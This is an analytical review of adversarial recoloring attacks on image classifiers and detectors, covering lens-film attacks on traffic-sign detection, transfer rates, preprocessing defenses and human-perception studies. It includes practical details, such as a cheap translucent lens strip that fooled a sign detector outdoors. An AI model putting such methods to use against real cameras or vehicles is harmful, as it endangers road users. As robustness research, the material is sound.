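Tiliwalidi and colleagues used a single translucent strip to attack YOLOv5, a network that finds and labels objects. They had trained it on Chinese traffic signs. The equipment cost less than $7. They filmed printed signs indoors with a Redmi K40 phone from 4.6 to 8.8 meters away. With two different signs in view, the attack succeeded on 96.3 percent of 4,772 video frames. With two identical signs, it succeeded on 78.2 percent of 1,630 frames, but the rate varied from 45 percent at 7.0 meters to 93 percent at 5.8 meters. Outdoors, with real signs, the success rate was 88.3 percent.

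These tests use far more pictures than Hu and Shi's, though neighboring video frames are nearly identical. They are only indirect evidence about films. Tiliwalidi and colleagues found that the strip's color made little difference, so its edges and the loss of contrast may matter more than the tint. In their simulations, however, a strip 90 percent as wide as the picture, with an opacity of 0.3, succeeded on 98.9 percent of images. Such a strip is close to a full film, and the result suggests that a detector of small, distant signs may be easier to disrupt than a classifier of whole photographs.

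### What the camera does to the tint

A colored film has a disadvantage compared with a digital filter because the camera's automatic white balance can counteract its tint. White balance estimates the color of the light in a scene and rescales the color channels to neutralize it, so that a white shirt looks white under a yellow lamp. A magenta film changes the image in much the same way as magenta light, and its tint reaches the sensor before the camera makes this correction.

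Suppose the scene averages to a mid-gray of 128 in every channel. The blended magenta film changes the average to about (179, 77, 179). If the camera corrects for this by rescaling each channel to bring its average back to 128, the purple leaf (126, 72, 126) becomes (90, 120, 90), which is green again but paler than the original. If the film only absorbed green light and added no haze, the same rescaling would restore the original color exactly. Real cameras correct color less precisely, and a very strong film may block so much of one channel that rescaling mostly amplifies noise.

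Cameras adapt to colored light. *SLAP* (2020), which describes an attack that projects colors onto objects, reports that the camera took a few frames to settle after the projection appeared. A film stays on the lens, so the camera has enough time to adapt to it.

Hu and Shi did not test white balance or exposure separately, and they don't report the phone's settings. They state that the choice of camera makes no difference, but give no data for this. In their physical tests, some of the film's effect remained in photos from one phone, and the classifier made many errors on those photos. They also tested the viewing angle and adjusted for printing losses, but that adjustment accounts for the printer, not the camera.

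White balance can also go wrong without an attacker. In *What Else Can Fool Deep Learning?*, Afifi and Brown (2019) simulated realistic white-balance errors on ImageNet photographs. ResNet-50's accuracy fell by 11 points, compared with 37 under the magenta film and fewer than 11 under a gray one. They found that simple rescaling corrects finished image files poorly, because cameras make nonlinear changes after white balancing. A defender should therefore try to remove a film's tint inside the camera.

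### Who can reach the lens?

The film attack assumes that the attacker can reach the camera or the space right in front of it. *The Fluorescent Veil* (2024), which presents an attack on traffic signs, calls this assumption "unrealistic", but Zhang and Wang (2022) argue in *ADVFilter* that malicious users can physically reach most cameras. Their filter bends the image instead of tinting it, and they tested it only in simulation, on handwritten digits.

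A stranger can easily reach the outside camera of a parked car, but not one on a tall pole or behind a locked cover. Someone who can reach the lens could also paint over it or break it. A film is more useful than paint only if the attacker wants the system to keep running and make mistakes without anyone noticing.

A strong magenta film is easy to notice, both on the lens and in the video, where it tints the sky, the road and every white surface in every frame. *Scratched Lenses, Shifted Depth* (2026) describes an attack that uses a small scratch on the lens or its cover, which a viewer can mistake for ordinary wear. A faint film might pass for dirt or haze, but at an intensity of 0.1 or 0.2 it fooled ResNet-50 on only 16 to 28 percent of images, even in simulation. The most plausible target is an unattended camera whose pictures go straight to software. Even there, software can easily detect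 a lasting color cast, because the video's average color shifts abruptly when the film goes on and stays shifted as the scene changes.

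## How often do the attacks succeed, and why do classifiers fall for them?

Published success rates for color attacks with white-box access range from about 50 to 100 percent, but most come from tests with different photographs, classifiers and limits on the recoloring. The limits matter most, because an attack allowed to turn a beige wall bright green will fool more classifiers than one allowed only to warm the wall's color slightly. If the limits are set arbitrarily, differences in success rates mostly reflect those limits.

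### A comparison at equal transfer

In the AdvCF paper, Zhao and colleagues dealt with this problem by loosening the limits on the other attacks until their images transferred about as well as AdvCF's. They used 1,000 photographs from the ImageNet-compatible dataset, from a 2017 contest on adversarial attacks and defenses. They measured transfer by making each attack's images against Inception v3 and then testing the same images on four other networks.

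The comparison includes ReColorAdv, an attack by Laidlaw and Feizi that uses gradients to move each color on a coarse grid to a new one. It penalizes changes that move similar colors apart and limits how much any pixel can change. The two noise attacks are I-FGSM, which takes many small steps under an $L_\infty$ bound, and DDN, which limits the overall ($L_2$) change. The table gives success rates in percent.

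| Attack | Seconds per image | Inception v3 (attacked) | AlexNet | ResNet-50 | VGG19 | DenseNet-121 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| I-FGSM (noise) | 10 | 100.0 | 30.1 | 34.5 | 36.7 | 33.2 |
| DDN (noise) | 10 | 100.0 | 25.9 | 34.8 | 36.4 | 34.6 |
| cAdv | 15 | 93.0 | 58.6 | 31.2 | 30.2 | 34.2 |
| ReColorAdv | 15 | 90.0 | 56.5 | 36.8 | 37.0 | 30.3 |
| AdvCF | 12 | 88.7 | 62.1 | 35.8 | 29.7 | 30.3 |
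| ColorFool | 40 | 60.2 | 69.6 | 41.6 | 27.2 | 29.3 |

Because of the tuning, the last four columns cannot show which attack transfers best, but the tuning makes it fairer to compare the attacks on speed, white-box success and appearance. The three color attacks that use gradients fooled Inception v3 on 89 to 93 percent of the photographs. With 1,000 photographs, chance could explain the gap between ReColorAdv and AdvCF, but probably not the gap between cAdv and AdvCF. ColorFool tries random shifts, up to 500 per photograph in this test, so it was the slowest attack and the least successful against Inception v3.

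The tuning did not equalize the attacks' success rates on AlexNet, the oldest of the networks. Noise fooled it on 26 to 30 percent of the photographs and recoloring on 57 to 70 percent. AlexNet might have made some of those errors without an attack, but the gap between the two kinds of attack is at least 26 points. On the other three networks, the noise attacks succeeded about 35 percent of the time on average and the color attacks 32 to 35 percent. AlexNet was also far more sensitive than GoogLeNet to Hu and Shi's colored films.

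I-FGSM needed a bound of 16/255 to transfer this well, eight times the bound the same researchers used in the ACE paper to keep noise invisible. Claims that recoloring transfers better than noise often rely on comparisons with much fainter noise. In *Unrestricted Adversarial Examples via Semantic Manipulation*, Bhattad and colleagues tested targeted transfer between ResNet50 and two other networks. cAdv's success rates were 29 and 31 percent, while I-FGSM's were 17 and 13 percent. But the largest change to any pixel value averaged about 114 steps out of 255 for cAdv and 13 for the noise. Some of cAdv's advantage may therefore come from the size of its changes rather than from color itself.

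### Why the earlier ACE figures don't fit

The ACE paper has a similar table for the same kind of photographs, again with Inception v3 as the white-box target. For this table, Zhao and colleagues did not adjust the attacks to transfer equally well. They ran cAdv at $k = 8$, its most realistic and weakest setting, whereas the later test used $k = 2$. They also counted transfer only on photographs that both networks had originally labeled the same way.

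The reported rates differ accordingly, with cAdv transferring to ResNet-50 11.3 percent of the time in the ACE paper and 31.2 percent in the AdvCF paper. The earlier table lists ReColorAdv at two strengths, and the stronger version transferred to ResNet-50 15.6 percent of the time, compared with 4.5 percent for the weaker one. ACE beat cAdv on three of the four networks, but a different $k$ could have reversed that result.

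Transfer also depends on the direction. AdvCF images made against ResNet-50 fooled AlexNet 71.0 percent of the time, while images made against AlexNet fooled ResNet-50 only 37.8 percent. Inception v3 was the hardest network to fool with images made against another network. Images from each of the other four fooled it only 16 to 17 percent of the time. Zhao and colleagues suspect that its complex design protects it, but they did not test this.

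### Scenes and privacy

Transfer matters to someone who wants to hide where a photograph was taken but doesn't know which classifier will process it. Zhao and colleagues tested AdvCF on 600 photographs from the Pixel Privacy research challenge, covering 60 kinds of place that people might want to keep private. With white-box access, it fooled each of the four scene classifiers on at least 98 percent of the photographs. When images made to fool one classifier were tested on another, the rate ranged from 38 to 79 percent, mostly higher than for objects. The researchers suggest that classifiers are less confident about scenes because different scenes contain many of the same things.

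The attack would protect roughly half of a user's photographs against an unknown network. Even a wrong label might reveal something, for example if the classifier mistook a hospital room for a nursing home.

### What survives image cleaning

A defender can process each picture before classifying it to try to remove what the attacker added. Bhattad and colleagues tried JPEG compression and feature squeezing, which includes reducing the number of color levels and smoothing the picture. They also tested the images on an adversarially trained ResNet-152. All the images came from white-box attacks on ResNet50. The table shows the percentage of attacks that still succeeded.

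| Attack on ResNet50 | No defense | JPEG, quality 75 | 4-bit color | 3 × 3 smoothing | Adversarially trained ResNet-152 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| I-FGSM (noise) | 100 | 12.7 | 28.6 | 21.6 | 1.4 |
| cAdv, k = 1 | 100 | 52.3 | 47.8 | 50.5 | 11.6 |
| cAdv, k = 2 | 99.9 | 46.6 | 42.8 | 46.5 | 19.4 |
| cAdv, k = 4 | 99.8 | 42.6 | 38.4 | 40.8 | 12.5 |
| cAdv, k = 8 | 99.8 | 38.2 | 36.6 | 37.7 | 10.0 |

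Raising $k$ keeps more of the picture near its true colors and makes the attack less likely to survive cleaning. The trend is steady for JPEG and most of the squeezing tests, but less regular for the adversarially trained network, where the attack worked best at $k = 2$. Bhattad and colleagues also found that the attack weakened when they gave the colorization network more hints.

cAdv did not win every test. With 5-bit color, 87 percent of the noise images survived, against 67 to 76 percent of the cAdv images. The sizes of the rounding steps probably explain this. A 5-bit picture has steps of about 8 out of 255, so noise of 13 steps gets through, while a 4-bit picture has steps of 17, which swallow much of it.

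The low numbers in the last column probably count only images that received the attacker's chosen label, although the paper calls them misclassification rates. *Natural Color Fool* reports that two adversarially trained ResNet-152 networks mislabeled 24 and 29 percent of ordinary photographs. If any wrong label counted, a network of this kind would be unlikely to make errors on only 1.4 percent of noise images. The adversarially trained network may therefore have mislabeled many more cAdv images than the 10 to 19 percent in the table.

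Zhao and colleagues repeated the test with the tuned attacks and measured how many successful images still fooled the target after stronger JPEG compression (quality 30), a 3 × 3 median filter, random resizing with padding, or conversion to grayscale. The first three weakened the noise attacks more than the color attacks, especially JPEG and the median filter, while grayscale conversion weakened the color attacks more. AdvCF was the most robust overall.

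A median filter replaces each pixel value with the middle value of its neighborhood. Suppose nine neighboring pixels of a road all have a blue value of 120. If a recoloring raises all nine to 160, the median is also 160, so the filter changes nothing. If a noise attack moves some of them to 112 and the rest to 128, the filter returns whichever value is in the majority, which erases the pattern the attacker calculated pixel by pixel.

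### Grayscale conversion and its cost

Converting a picture to gray should undo cAdv almost completely. cAdv doesn't change the lightness channel, so the gray version of an attacked picture is nearly the same as the gray version of the original. ACE and AdvCF use tone curves that change brightness as well as color, so part of their effect remains after the conversion.

*Natural Color Fool* gives figures for checking this. The attacks, all at their default settings, generated images against Inception v3, and VGG-19 then labeled them. The table shows the percentage that VGG-19 got wrong. "Hue shifts" is Hosseini and Poovendran's random attack.

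| Images | No processing | After JPEG | After grayscale |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unaltered photographs | 11.4 | 17.4 | 26.7 |
| ReColorAdv | 19.9 | 26.9 | 34.4 |
| cAdv | 23.4 | 30.6 | 27.8 |
| ACE | 24.1 | 31.2 | 30.8 |
| ColorFool | 31.8 | 42.1 | 31.1 |
| Hue shifts | 45.8 | 52.7 | 33.6 |
| Natural Color Fool | 57.7 | 62.6 | 37.9 |

VGG-19's error rate was 12.0 percentage points higher on cAdv images than on unaltered photographs, but only 1.1 points higher after grayscale conversion. ReColorAdv kept nearly all of its effect after conversion. It also resisted grayscale conversion best among the color attacks in the test of the tuned attacks. Zhao and colleagues think ReColorAdv relies more on changes in brightness than in color.

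Converting images to grayscale as a defense more than doubled VGG-19's errors on unaltered photographs. It also increased errors against cAdv, ACE and ReColorAdv. It helped only against the two strongest attacks, and it made little difference for ColorFool. These results are for transferred images, however. White-box attacks start from an error rate near 100 percent, so the conversion could reduce errors much more if the attacker doesn't know about it. An attacker who does know can include the conversion in the gradient calculation and look for changes in brightness instead.

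*Natural Color Fool* reports that JPEG compression and some other cleaning methods make its images transfer better. In the same table, the raw success rate rises from 57.7 to 62.6 percent with JPEG, an increase of 4.9 points, but VGG-19's error rate on unaltered photographs rises by 6.0 points. The compression seems to make the classifier less accurate in general and to leave the attack about as strong as it was.

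### Transformers and newer defenses

The classifiers in these comparisons mostly date from 2012 to 2017. Many newer classifiers are vision transformers, which cut a picture into patches and weigh every patch against the others. In *Enhancing Diffusion-based Unrestricted Adversarial Attacks via Adversary Preferences Alignment*, Jiang, Chen and colleagues (2025) reran several color attacks on such networks as baselines for a new attack, using the same 1,000-image dataset. Here are the error rates, in percent, for images made to fool ResNet-50.

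| Images | ResNet-50 (attacked) | ViT-B | Swin-B | PVT-v2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unaltered photographs | 7.0 | 8.9 | 3.5 | 3.6 |
| Hue shifts | 88.0 | 35.3 | 20.3 | 19.6 |
| cAdv | 97.2 | 30.6 | 19.3 | 20.2 |
| ColorFool | 90.1 | 15.4 | 5.9 | 6.8 |
| Natural Color Fool | 91.4 | 36.8 | 19.8 | 21.7 |

Recoloring attacks transfer to transformers, but less often than to most of the older networks. ColorFool attacks hardly transfer to them at all. ColorFool stops at the first image that fools the network under attack, which leaves little margin for fooling a different one. Attacking a transformer directly still works well. cAdv fooled ViT-B on 96.5 percent of the photographs using the network's gradients, and ColorFool fooled it on 83.1 percent by trial and error.

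Larger transformers seem harder to fool. In *NatADiff*, Collins, French and colleagues (2025) ran Natural Color Fool against ViT-H, the largest network they examined. The attack succeeded on only 50.6 percent of the images, even though it could use ViT-H's gradients. Images made against ResNet-50 fooled ViT-H 17.2 percent of the time, but ViT-H already mislabeled 10.9 percent of the originals. Attacks made against ResNet-50 fooled Swin-B 31.7 percent of the time in their test and 19.8 percent in Jiang and colleagues' test, so details of the set-up can evidently change the success rate by ten points.

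Newer defenses against noise do little against recoloring. Jiang and colleagues made images to fool ViT-B and tested them on an adversarially trained Inception v3, with and without further protection. One protection, DiffPure, cleans the picture with a diffusion model, a network that generates images by removing noise step by step. DiffPure raised the error rates on the four kinds of recolored images by 12 to 16 points. It also raised the error rate on unaltered photographs by about 9 points, so the cleaning again damaged pictures without removing the attack. JPEG compression cut the error rate on cAdv images from 19.9 to 11.1 percent but had almost no effect on the other three attacks. An adversarially trained ViT-B mislabeled 21 percent of the cAdv images and 31 to 39 percent of the others. It has the same architecture as the network under attack, which may have helped the images transfer.

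These two evaluations did not include ACE or AdvCF. The nearest evidence is from *Natural Color Fool*, which tested ACE on three early transformers in 2022. ACE images made against ResNet-18 raised DeiT-S's error rate from 5.8 to 9.1 percent, while cAdv images raised it to 30.4 percent. ACE's default penalty keeps its changes small, and AdvCF at $\varepsilon = 16$ would probably transfer better.

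Recoloring is also no longer the strongest kind of unrestricted attack. Jiang and colleagues use a diffusion model to alter details throughout a picture. Their images made against ResNet-50 fooled the other nine networks 88 percent of the time on average, compared with 42 percent for Natural Color Fool. *TRAIL* (2025) reports that another diffusion attack also transfers better than cAdv, ColorFool, ReColorAdv and Natural Color Fool.

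CLIP-type models learn from captioned pictures and can sort images into classes that a user describes in words. *X-Transfer Attacks* (2025) demonstrates single noise patterns that fool such models across many pictures and tasks. This doesn't show how the models respond to recoloring, because weakness to one kind of change doesn't reliably predict weakness to another. In the tests of Collins and colleagues, for instance, noise made against ResNet-50 had no measurable effect on ViT-H, while recoloring had a small effect.

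### Colors typical of another class

The most intuitive explanation for these errors is that classifiers associate certain colors with certain objects. When Bhattad and colleagues recolored a photograph of a car to make a classifier label it "tench", a kind of fish, the gray road turned blue. The classifier labeled the picture "tench" although the car was still plainly visible, and Bhattad and colleagues suppose that it mistook the blue road for the sea. Pictures altered to be labeled "golf cart" took on a green tint, and golf carts usually stand on grass.

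Collins and colleagues describe a more general version of this idea. A classifier can lower its training loss by learning cues that often accompany an object, such as water around a shark, and may then fail on a shark lying on sand. Different networks learn the same cues from similar training pictures, which would also explain why such errors transfer between networks.

The experiment showed that the classifier mislabels these pictures, but not that the blue road is the reason. The optimizer changed the whole image to fool one network, and the road is only the part that a person notices. The tench is also a freshwater fish, so the sea is an odd cue for it. A direct test would paint many roads the same blue without optimization, then compare how often the classifier outputs "tench" for blue roads and for red or yellow ones. Bhattad and colleagues left such work for later.

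Another weakness of the examples is that they come from the version of cAdv that retrains the colorization network. Bhattad and colleagues saw much less of the target class's colors in the version that produced the published success rates.

There is better evidence that classifiers use color in general. VGG-19's error rate rose from 11.4 percent to 26.7 percent on grayscale versions of the photographs, though part of that rise may be due to a lack of grayscale pictures in its training. It still labeled almost three quarters of the photographs correctly, so color seems to help with a minority of pictures, and an attacker can exploit that dependence.

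Training a network to rely on shape evidently isn't enough to make it ignore color. A ResNet that Jiang and colleagues tested, trained in this way, mislabeled 49.6 percent of the hue-shifted images, against 49.7 percent for an ordinary ResNet-50. The two networks' error rates on the other three color attacks were also within about three points of each other. A second ResNet, trained to balance shape and texture, made roughly a third fewer errors on most of the attacks.

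A network's training may affect how easily color changes fool it. Zhao and colleagues attacked NIMA, a model that predicts how attractive people will find a photograph, by trying to lower its scores for good photographs below the threshold for high quality. Noise succeeded every time, even with a bound of 1/255. The two versions of AdvCF that imitate Instagram styles succeeded on only 26 and 39 percent of photographs, though both had worked well against an object classifier. Zhao and colleagues suggest that NIMA has learned to judge overall color properly because its task depends on it. This is a conjecture, since the two tasks also differ in other ways.

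### Color edges and smooth areas

Bhattad and colleagues offer a second explanation, specific to cAdv. A classifier trained on ImageNet has probably never encountered cAdv's isoluminant blobs, patches that differ from their surroundings only in color, and may respond to them unpredictably. Bhattad and colleagues observed the patches but did not measure how much they contribute to the attack's success. One could test this by removing the patches from attacked images, or adding them at random to ordinary photographs, and counting the classifier's errors.

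Other attacks cause errors without such patches, so at most the patches give cAdv an extra way to cause them. A colored film causes many errors even though it tints the whole picture evenly. AdvCF also cannot put a pink patch on a perfectly even wall, yet it fooled Inception v3 on most of the photographs.

The smoothness of the changes explains why the attacks survive cleaning. *Natural Color Fool* tests a ResNeXt network with built-in layers that remove noise from its internal signals. The network mislabeled 60.1 percent of the attacked images and 19.8 percent of the originals. The paper conjectures that these layers target fine-grained disturbances, which a recolored image barely contains. The results with JPEG and median filters support this. But smoothness does not explain why the classifier gives a wrong answer in the first place, since an ordinary warm photo filter is just as smooth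 and seldom changes the label.

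## Do the images look natural to people?

The changes that color attacks make are large enough to see, so whether they look natural is a question for human viewers. Researchers have put three different questions to them:

- Can a viewer tell the attacked image from its original? If not, the image is indistinguishable.
- Does the image look modified to someone who sees it alone? If not, it is non-suspicious.
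- Would someone find the image good enough to share?

The same picture can seem natural by one measure and unnatural by another. A holiday photograph with a heavy sepia filter is obviously edited and easy to tell from its original, but people share such pictures every day. A portrait with faintly green skin might pass for a real photograph taken in bad light, but its owner would not post it. The main user studies of color attacks gave viewers different tasks, which explains why their results seem to contradict each other.

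### Picking the real photograph in three seconds

In *Unrestricted Adversarial Examples via Semantic Manipulation*, Bhattad and colleagues tested cAdv on 598 workers from Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small paid tasks. In each trial, a worker saw an attacked picture and an unaltered one together for three seconds and had to pick the realistic one. The study used 200 attacked images per attack, and at least ten workers judged each pair. An attack's score is the share of trials in which workers picked its image, so 0.5 means they could not tell which picture was fake.

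The table gives the scores with two measures of how much each attack changed the pixels, on a scale from 0 to 1. I-FGSM, which the paper calls BIM, and the Carlini-Wagner attack both add noise. Bhattad and colleagues also ran I-FGSM with much looser bounds, to bring its changes closer in size to those of their own attacks.

| Attack | Largest change | Overall change (L2) | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
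| Carlini-Wagner noise | 0.054 | 0.026 | 0.506 |
| I-FGSM noise | 0.051 | 0.030 | 0.497 |
| I-FGSM, enlarged | 0.21 | 0.118 | 0.355 |
| I-FGSM, enlarged further | 0.347 | 0.119 | 0.332 |
| cAdv, k = 2 | 0.489 | 0.098 | 0.437 |
| cAdv, k = 4 | 0.448 | 0.071 | 0.473 |
| cAdv, k = 8 | 0.425 | 0.059 | 0.476 |

Workers rejected images with the strongest noise two times out of three but picked cAdv's images almost half the time, even though cAdv's largest pixel changes were bigger. This is good evidence that the size of the largest pixel change is a poor guide to how natural a picture looks. The comparison somewhat favors cAdv, because the strongest noise changed the pictures more overall.

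The 0.476 that the paper's text reports as cAdv's average is the score of its best setting. At $k = 1$, the setting that best survived JPEG compression, cAdv scored 0.427. For the two faint noise attacks, the main table lists 0.506 for I-FGSM and 0.497 for Carlini-Wagner, but a table in the appendix swaps these scores. The text and a third table match the appendix, so the error is probably in the main table. It makes little difference, because both scores are practically 0.5.

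It is unclear whether 0.473 is also practically 0.5. With 600 pairs and ten judgments each, there were at least 6,000 choices per attack. If these were independent, chance would rarely produce a score below 0.487, so 0.473 would mean that workers noticed something. But the same 200 attacked images appeared repeatedly, which widens the margin of error, and the paper does not report one.

A bigger problem shows up when the scores are broken down by what the photograph depicts.

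| Subject | cAdv, k = 4 | I-FGSM (faint noise) |
|---|---|---|
| Merganser (a duck) | 0.65 | 0.75 |
| Sandbar | 0.59 | 0.63 |
| Hyena | 0.58 | 0.67 |
| Golf cart | 0.48 | 0.48 |
| Tarantula | 0.46 | 0.49 |
| Nautilus | 0.46 | 0.44 |
| Beacon | 0.45 | 0.48 |
| Umbrella | 0.43 | 0.39 |
| Pretzel | 0.35 | 0.38 |
| Photocopier | 0.30 | 0.27 |

Workers picked the merganser image with faint noise three times out of four. They cannot have preferred it that often to the same image without noise, so they must have seen it next to a picture of something else. The number of pairs supports this. Showing each of the 200 attacked images only with its own original would have produced 200 different pairs, but the paper reports 600. It never states that the two pictures in a pair showed the same scene.

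Bhattad and colleagues acknowledge that users were biased toward some classes. This bias is large compared with the effect they wanted to measure. Switching from faint noise to cAdv lowered the score by about 0.02 on average, while switching from a photocopier to a merganser raised it by 0.35 for cAdv and 0.48 for noise. Averaging over the ten classes cancels most of this preference. However, a worker who picks an image because it shows a duck provides no information about the attack, and each such choice pulls the average toward 0.5.

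The study therefore measured how often people in a hurry judge a recolored picture to be the more realistic of two, usually with different subjects. It did not test whether people can tell an attacked image from its original, though the comparison it used may be more relevant to someone scrolling past a picture on a phone.

### Choosing a picture to share

Zhao and colleagues showed each Mechanical Turk worker an original photograph with two attacked versions below it, made by different attacks. They asked the worker to imagine posting a picture on a platform such as Facebook and to choose the more acceptable version.

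The study covered AdvCF, cAdv, ColorFool and ReColorAdv, at the settings that made them transfer about equally well. It used the 222 photographs on which all four attacks had fooled at least one network they were not made against. To catch careless workers, the researchers mixed in control questions that showed two identical attacked images. For each photograph, they kept only the answers of the ten workers who had done best on these controls, which left 262 of the 346 participants.

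The table shows how often workers chose the attack in the row over the attack in the column, in percent.

| | cAdv | ReColorAdv | AdvCF | ColorFool |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| cAdv | – | 55.7 | 68.0 | 74.0 |
| ReColorAdv | 44.3 | – | 67.1 | 69.7 |
| AdvCF | 32.0 | 32.9 | – | 60.1 |
| ColorFool | 26.0 | 30.3 | 39.9 | – |

The attacks rank in the same order in every comparison, with cAdv first, followed by ReColorAdv, AdvCF and ColorFool. Each percentage is based on about 2,220 choices, so AdvCF's losses to cAdv and ReColorAdv are unlikely to be due to chance. Zhao and colleagues published these results even though AdvCF is their own attack.

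This result also conflicts with the same group's earlier ACE paper, which presented the tone-curve filter as the better-looking attack and criticized cAdv for its color stains. The ACE paper based that claim on example pictures and pixel measurements, and the AdvCF paper lists the user study as one of its additions. In the study, people preferred cAdv to the filter about two times out of three, even with cAdv at $k = 2$, which protects fewer colors than the $k = 8$ used in the ACE paper.

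The study doesn't quite refute the older claim, because it tested AdvCF, not ACE. At the settings used, AdvCF changes pictures much more than ACE. A gentler filter might have won more comparisons, but it would have fooled fewer networks, and the researchers had tuned the attacks to avoid that imbalance.

Zhao and colleagues examined the images to find out why workers chose as they did. ReColorAdv restricts changes in color more than changes in brightness, so its results look like faded photographs. cAdv makes local changes, while AdvCF's tone curve recolors the whole image. Workers chose AdvCF when the new colors happened to suit the scene, and cAdv when AdvCF turned some object an unnatural color. ColorFool lost because it gave odd colors to objects outside its four sensitive categories and left visible errors at the edges of its regions.

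Workers had to choose which of two pictures they would share and could not answer "neither", so cAdv's 68 percent does not show whether they liked both pictures or found both ugly. The original photograph above each pair may also have led them to choose the version closer to it. Showing the original seems inconsistent with the AdvCF paper's own argument that people see adversarial images without the originals. Workers also judged the pictures at 224 by 224 pixels, which is smaller than the photographs people usually post and makes blemishes easy to miss.

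### Rating one picture at a time

SCOOTER, the testing framework of Fazlija and colleagues, deals with the question that matters most for a non-suspicious image: does it look modified when seen alone? They call this imperceptibility, a word that other papers use for changes nobody can see even beside the original. Their definition turns it into something measurable. If $R_H(x)$ is the rating that people give an image for how real it looks, an attack that turns images $x$ into images $x'$ has to satisfy

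$$\big|\,\mathbb{E}[R_H(x')] - \mathbb{E}[R_H(x)]\,\big| \le \Delta$$

where $\mathbb{E}$ is the average over images and raters, and $\Delta$ is a tolerance. The comparison is with the collection that the originals came from, not with an ideal photograph. ImageNet pictures are often blurry or badly lit, and an attacked image may be just as blurry without losing points. The same definition would also work for cartoons or video game scenes.

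Participants came from Prolific, a recruitment service for online studies, and had declared that they were fluent in English and not colorblind. They then had to pass several checks:

1. They identified the digit, or the absence of one, in five pictures made of colored dots, like those an optician uses. A single mistake ended the study.
2. They read an explanation of image editing and found the edited picture in at least five of six pairs. The researchers had made these edits by hand, without using any attack.
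3. They rated 106 pictures one by one, of which 50 were real photographs, 50 were attacked images and 6 were attention checks. Three of the checks were badly corrupted pictures, and three contained a written instruction to choose a certain answer. Failing two of the six led to exclusion.

Participants rated the pictures on a scale from −2 ("definitely modified") through 0 ("unsure") to +2 ("definitely real"). Each person saw a random selection, so they might never see both versions of a photograph. They had no time limit and spent an average of about seven seconds on each picture.

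According to the paper, the color test removed 104 people and the comprehension check removed 117, while 346 completed the study. (The AdvCF study also had 346 workers, by coincidence.) Many of those who failed the color test had never used the "I don't see a digit" option, which suggests inattention more than colorblindness. The recruitment figures are not fully reliable, since the categories add up to the number of people invited in only two of the six experiments.

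Raters selected for their ability to spot edits might judge attack images more harshly than the general public would. The cAdv experiment tested this on a small scale by adding ratings from seven people who had found only four of the six edited pictures. The average for cAdv's images moved from −1.67 to −1.65, so a slightly looser threshold would not have changed the outcome.

### The tolerance of 0.2

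SCOOTER uses an equivalence test to check whether attacked images look as real as the originals. An ordinary significance test cannot show this, since it can miss a difference when there are too few raters. The equivalence test assumes that the gap between real and attacked images is larger than the tolerance, and an attack passes only if the ratings rule this out in both directions. An attack whose images looked clearly *more* real than the originals would therefore fail too.

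The tolerance of 0.2 rating points comes from a simulation. Fazlija and colleagues drew 50 million random groups of 50 participants from each of their first three experiments and averaged each group's ratings of the real photographs. In the most variable experiment, this average ran from 0.75 to 1.11, or roughly 0.2 either side of the overall average. The tolerance reflects how much ratings of real photographs vary with the choice of participants, but it does not measure how large a gap would make someone suspicious in practice.

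In the same simulation, 50 people were enough for stable averages, so the later experiments used 50 each. Fazlija, Orlov and colleagues (2024) had planned for at least 600 people per attack and a slider from −100 to +100 in *How Real Is Real?*, which describes a prototype of SCOOTER.

Because the test uses averages, an attack could pass even if a few of its images looked very unnatural. If 7 percent of its images looked as bad as those of the worst attack in the study, and the rest looked exactly as real as their originals, the average gap would be 0.19, just inside the tolerance.

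### How the attacks did

The study's three color attacks were cAdv, Natural Color Fool, and Hosseini and Poovendran's random hue shifts. The other three, DiffAttack, AdvPP and ACA, alter pictures with diffusion models. All six attacked the same classifier, a ResNet-50 adversarially trained against noise. The researchers picked 2,966 ImageNet pictures that this network labeled correctly with high confidence, and removed any with watermarks, borders or visible filters.

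The participants gave 17,300 ratings to real photographs and 17,300 to attacked images. The gap in the table is the average rating for real photographs minus the average rating for attacked images.

| Attack | Success rate (%) | Attacked images | Real photographs | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AdvPP | 8.1 | −0.52 | 0.59 | 1.11 |
| ACA | 42.8 | −1.16 | 0.72 | 1.87 |
| Hue shifts | 14.2 | −1.06 | 0.92 | 1.98 |
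| DiffAttack | 45.2 | −1.39 | 1.00 | 2.39 |
| cAdv | 30.8 | −1.67 | 0.92 | 2.59 |
| Natural Color Fool | 92.2 | −1.69 | 1.03 | 2.72 |

None of the attacks came close to passing. Even AdvPP's gap was more than five times the tolerance. A seventh attack, tested later on 50 more people, also failed, with a gap of 1.01. Although it was designed to transfer between networks, only 108 of its 2,966 images fooled the target.

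Random hue shifts, though cruder, looked more natural than cAdv and Natural Color Fool, which choose colors in far more elaborate ways. Fazlija and colleagues describe the hue-shifted images as subtly grayish, while Natural Color Fool often colors the whole picture strongly and cAdv adds distinctive patches of color. These patches sound much like the stains criticized in the ACE paper, but Fazlija and colleagues had no rival attack to promote.

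The ranking may not be a fair comparison, though, because participants rated only images that had fooled the classifier. Hue shifts succeeded on 14 percent of the photographs, probably those on which a mild shift was enough, while Natural Color Fool succeeded on 92 percent, including many hard cases. Across all seven attacks, the rank correlation between success rate and gap is about 0.8, so the more successful attacks tended to be more visible. This is at odds with the researchers' conclusion that success against the classifier does not correlate with how real the images look. Seven attacks are too few to prove a pattern, but stronger changes may simply fool more classifiers and be noticed more often.

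An image's rating also depends on the other images shown with it. Real photographs averaged about 1.0 when they were mixed with Natural Color Fool's garish pictures, but only 0.59 when they were mixed with AdvPP's subtle ones. Participants in the AdvPP and ACA experiments also took about four minutes longer in total. When the fakes are hard to spot, people start to doubt the real photographs too. The gap between the ratings of real and attacked images is therefore a better measure than the rating of the attacked images alone.

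### Near chance in one study, near the bottom in another

cAdv scored 0.473 at $k = 4$ when workers had to pick the real picture from a pair, which looks like a near-perfect disguise. In SCOOTER, at the same $k$ and with the same number of hints, its images averaged −1.67 on a scale that ends at −2. For the average to be that low, at least 67 percent of the ratings must have been "definitely modified".

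Careless workers explain at most part of the difference. The older study excluded only people who finished in under 30 seconds, and guessing moves the score toward 0.5. But the enlarged noise scored 0.332, so no more than 66 percent of workers were guessing, even if the rest recognized that noise every time. In that extreme case, the attentive third would still have picked cAdv's images about 42 percent of the time. This calculation assumes that people guessed equally often for every attack. If workers chose the nicer subject whenever they saw nothing obviously wrong, cAdv's true visibility could be higher.

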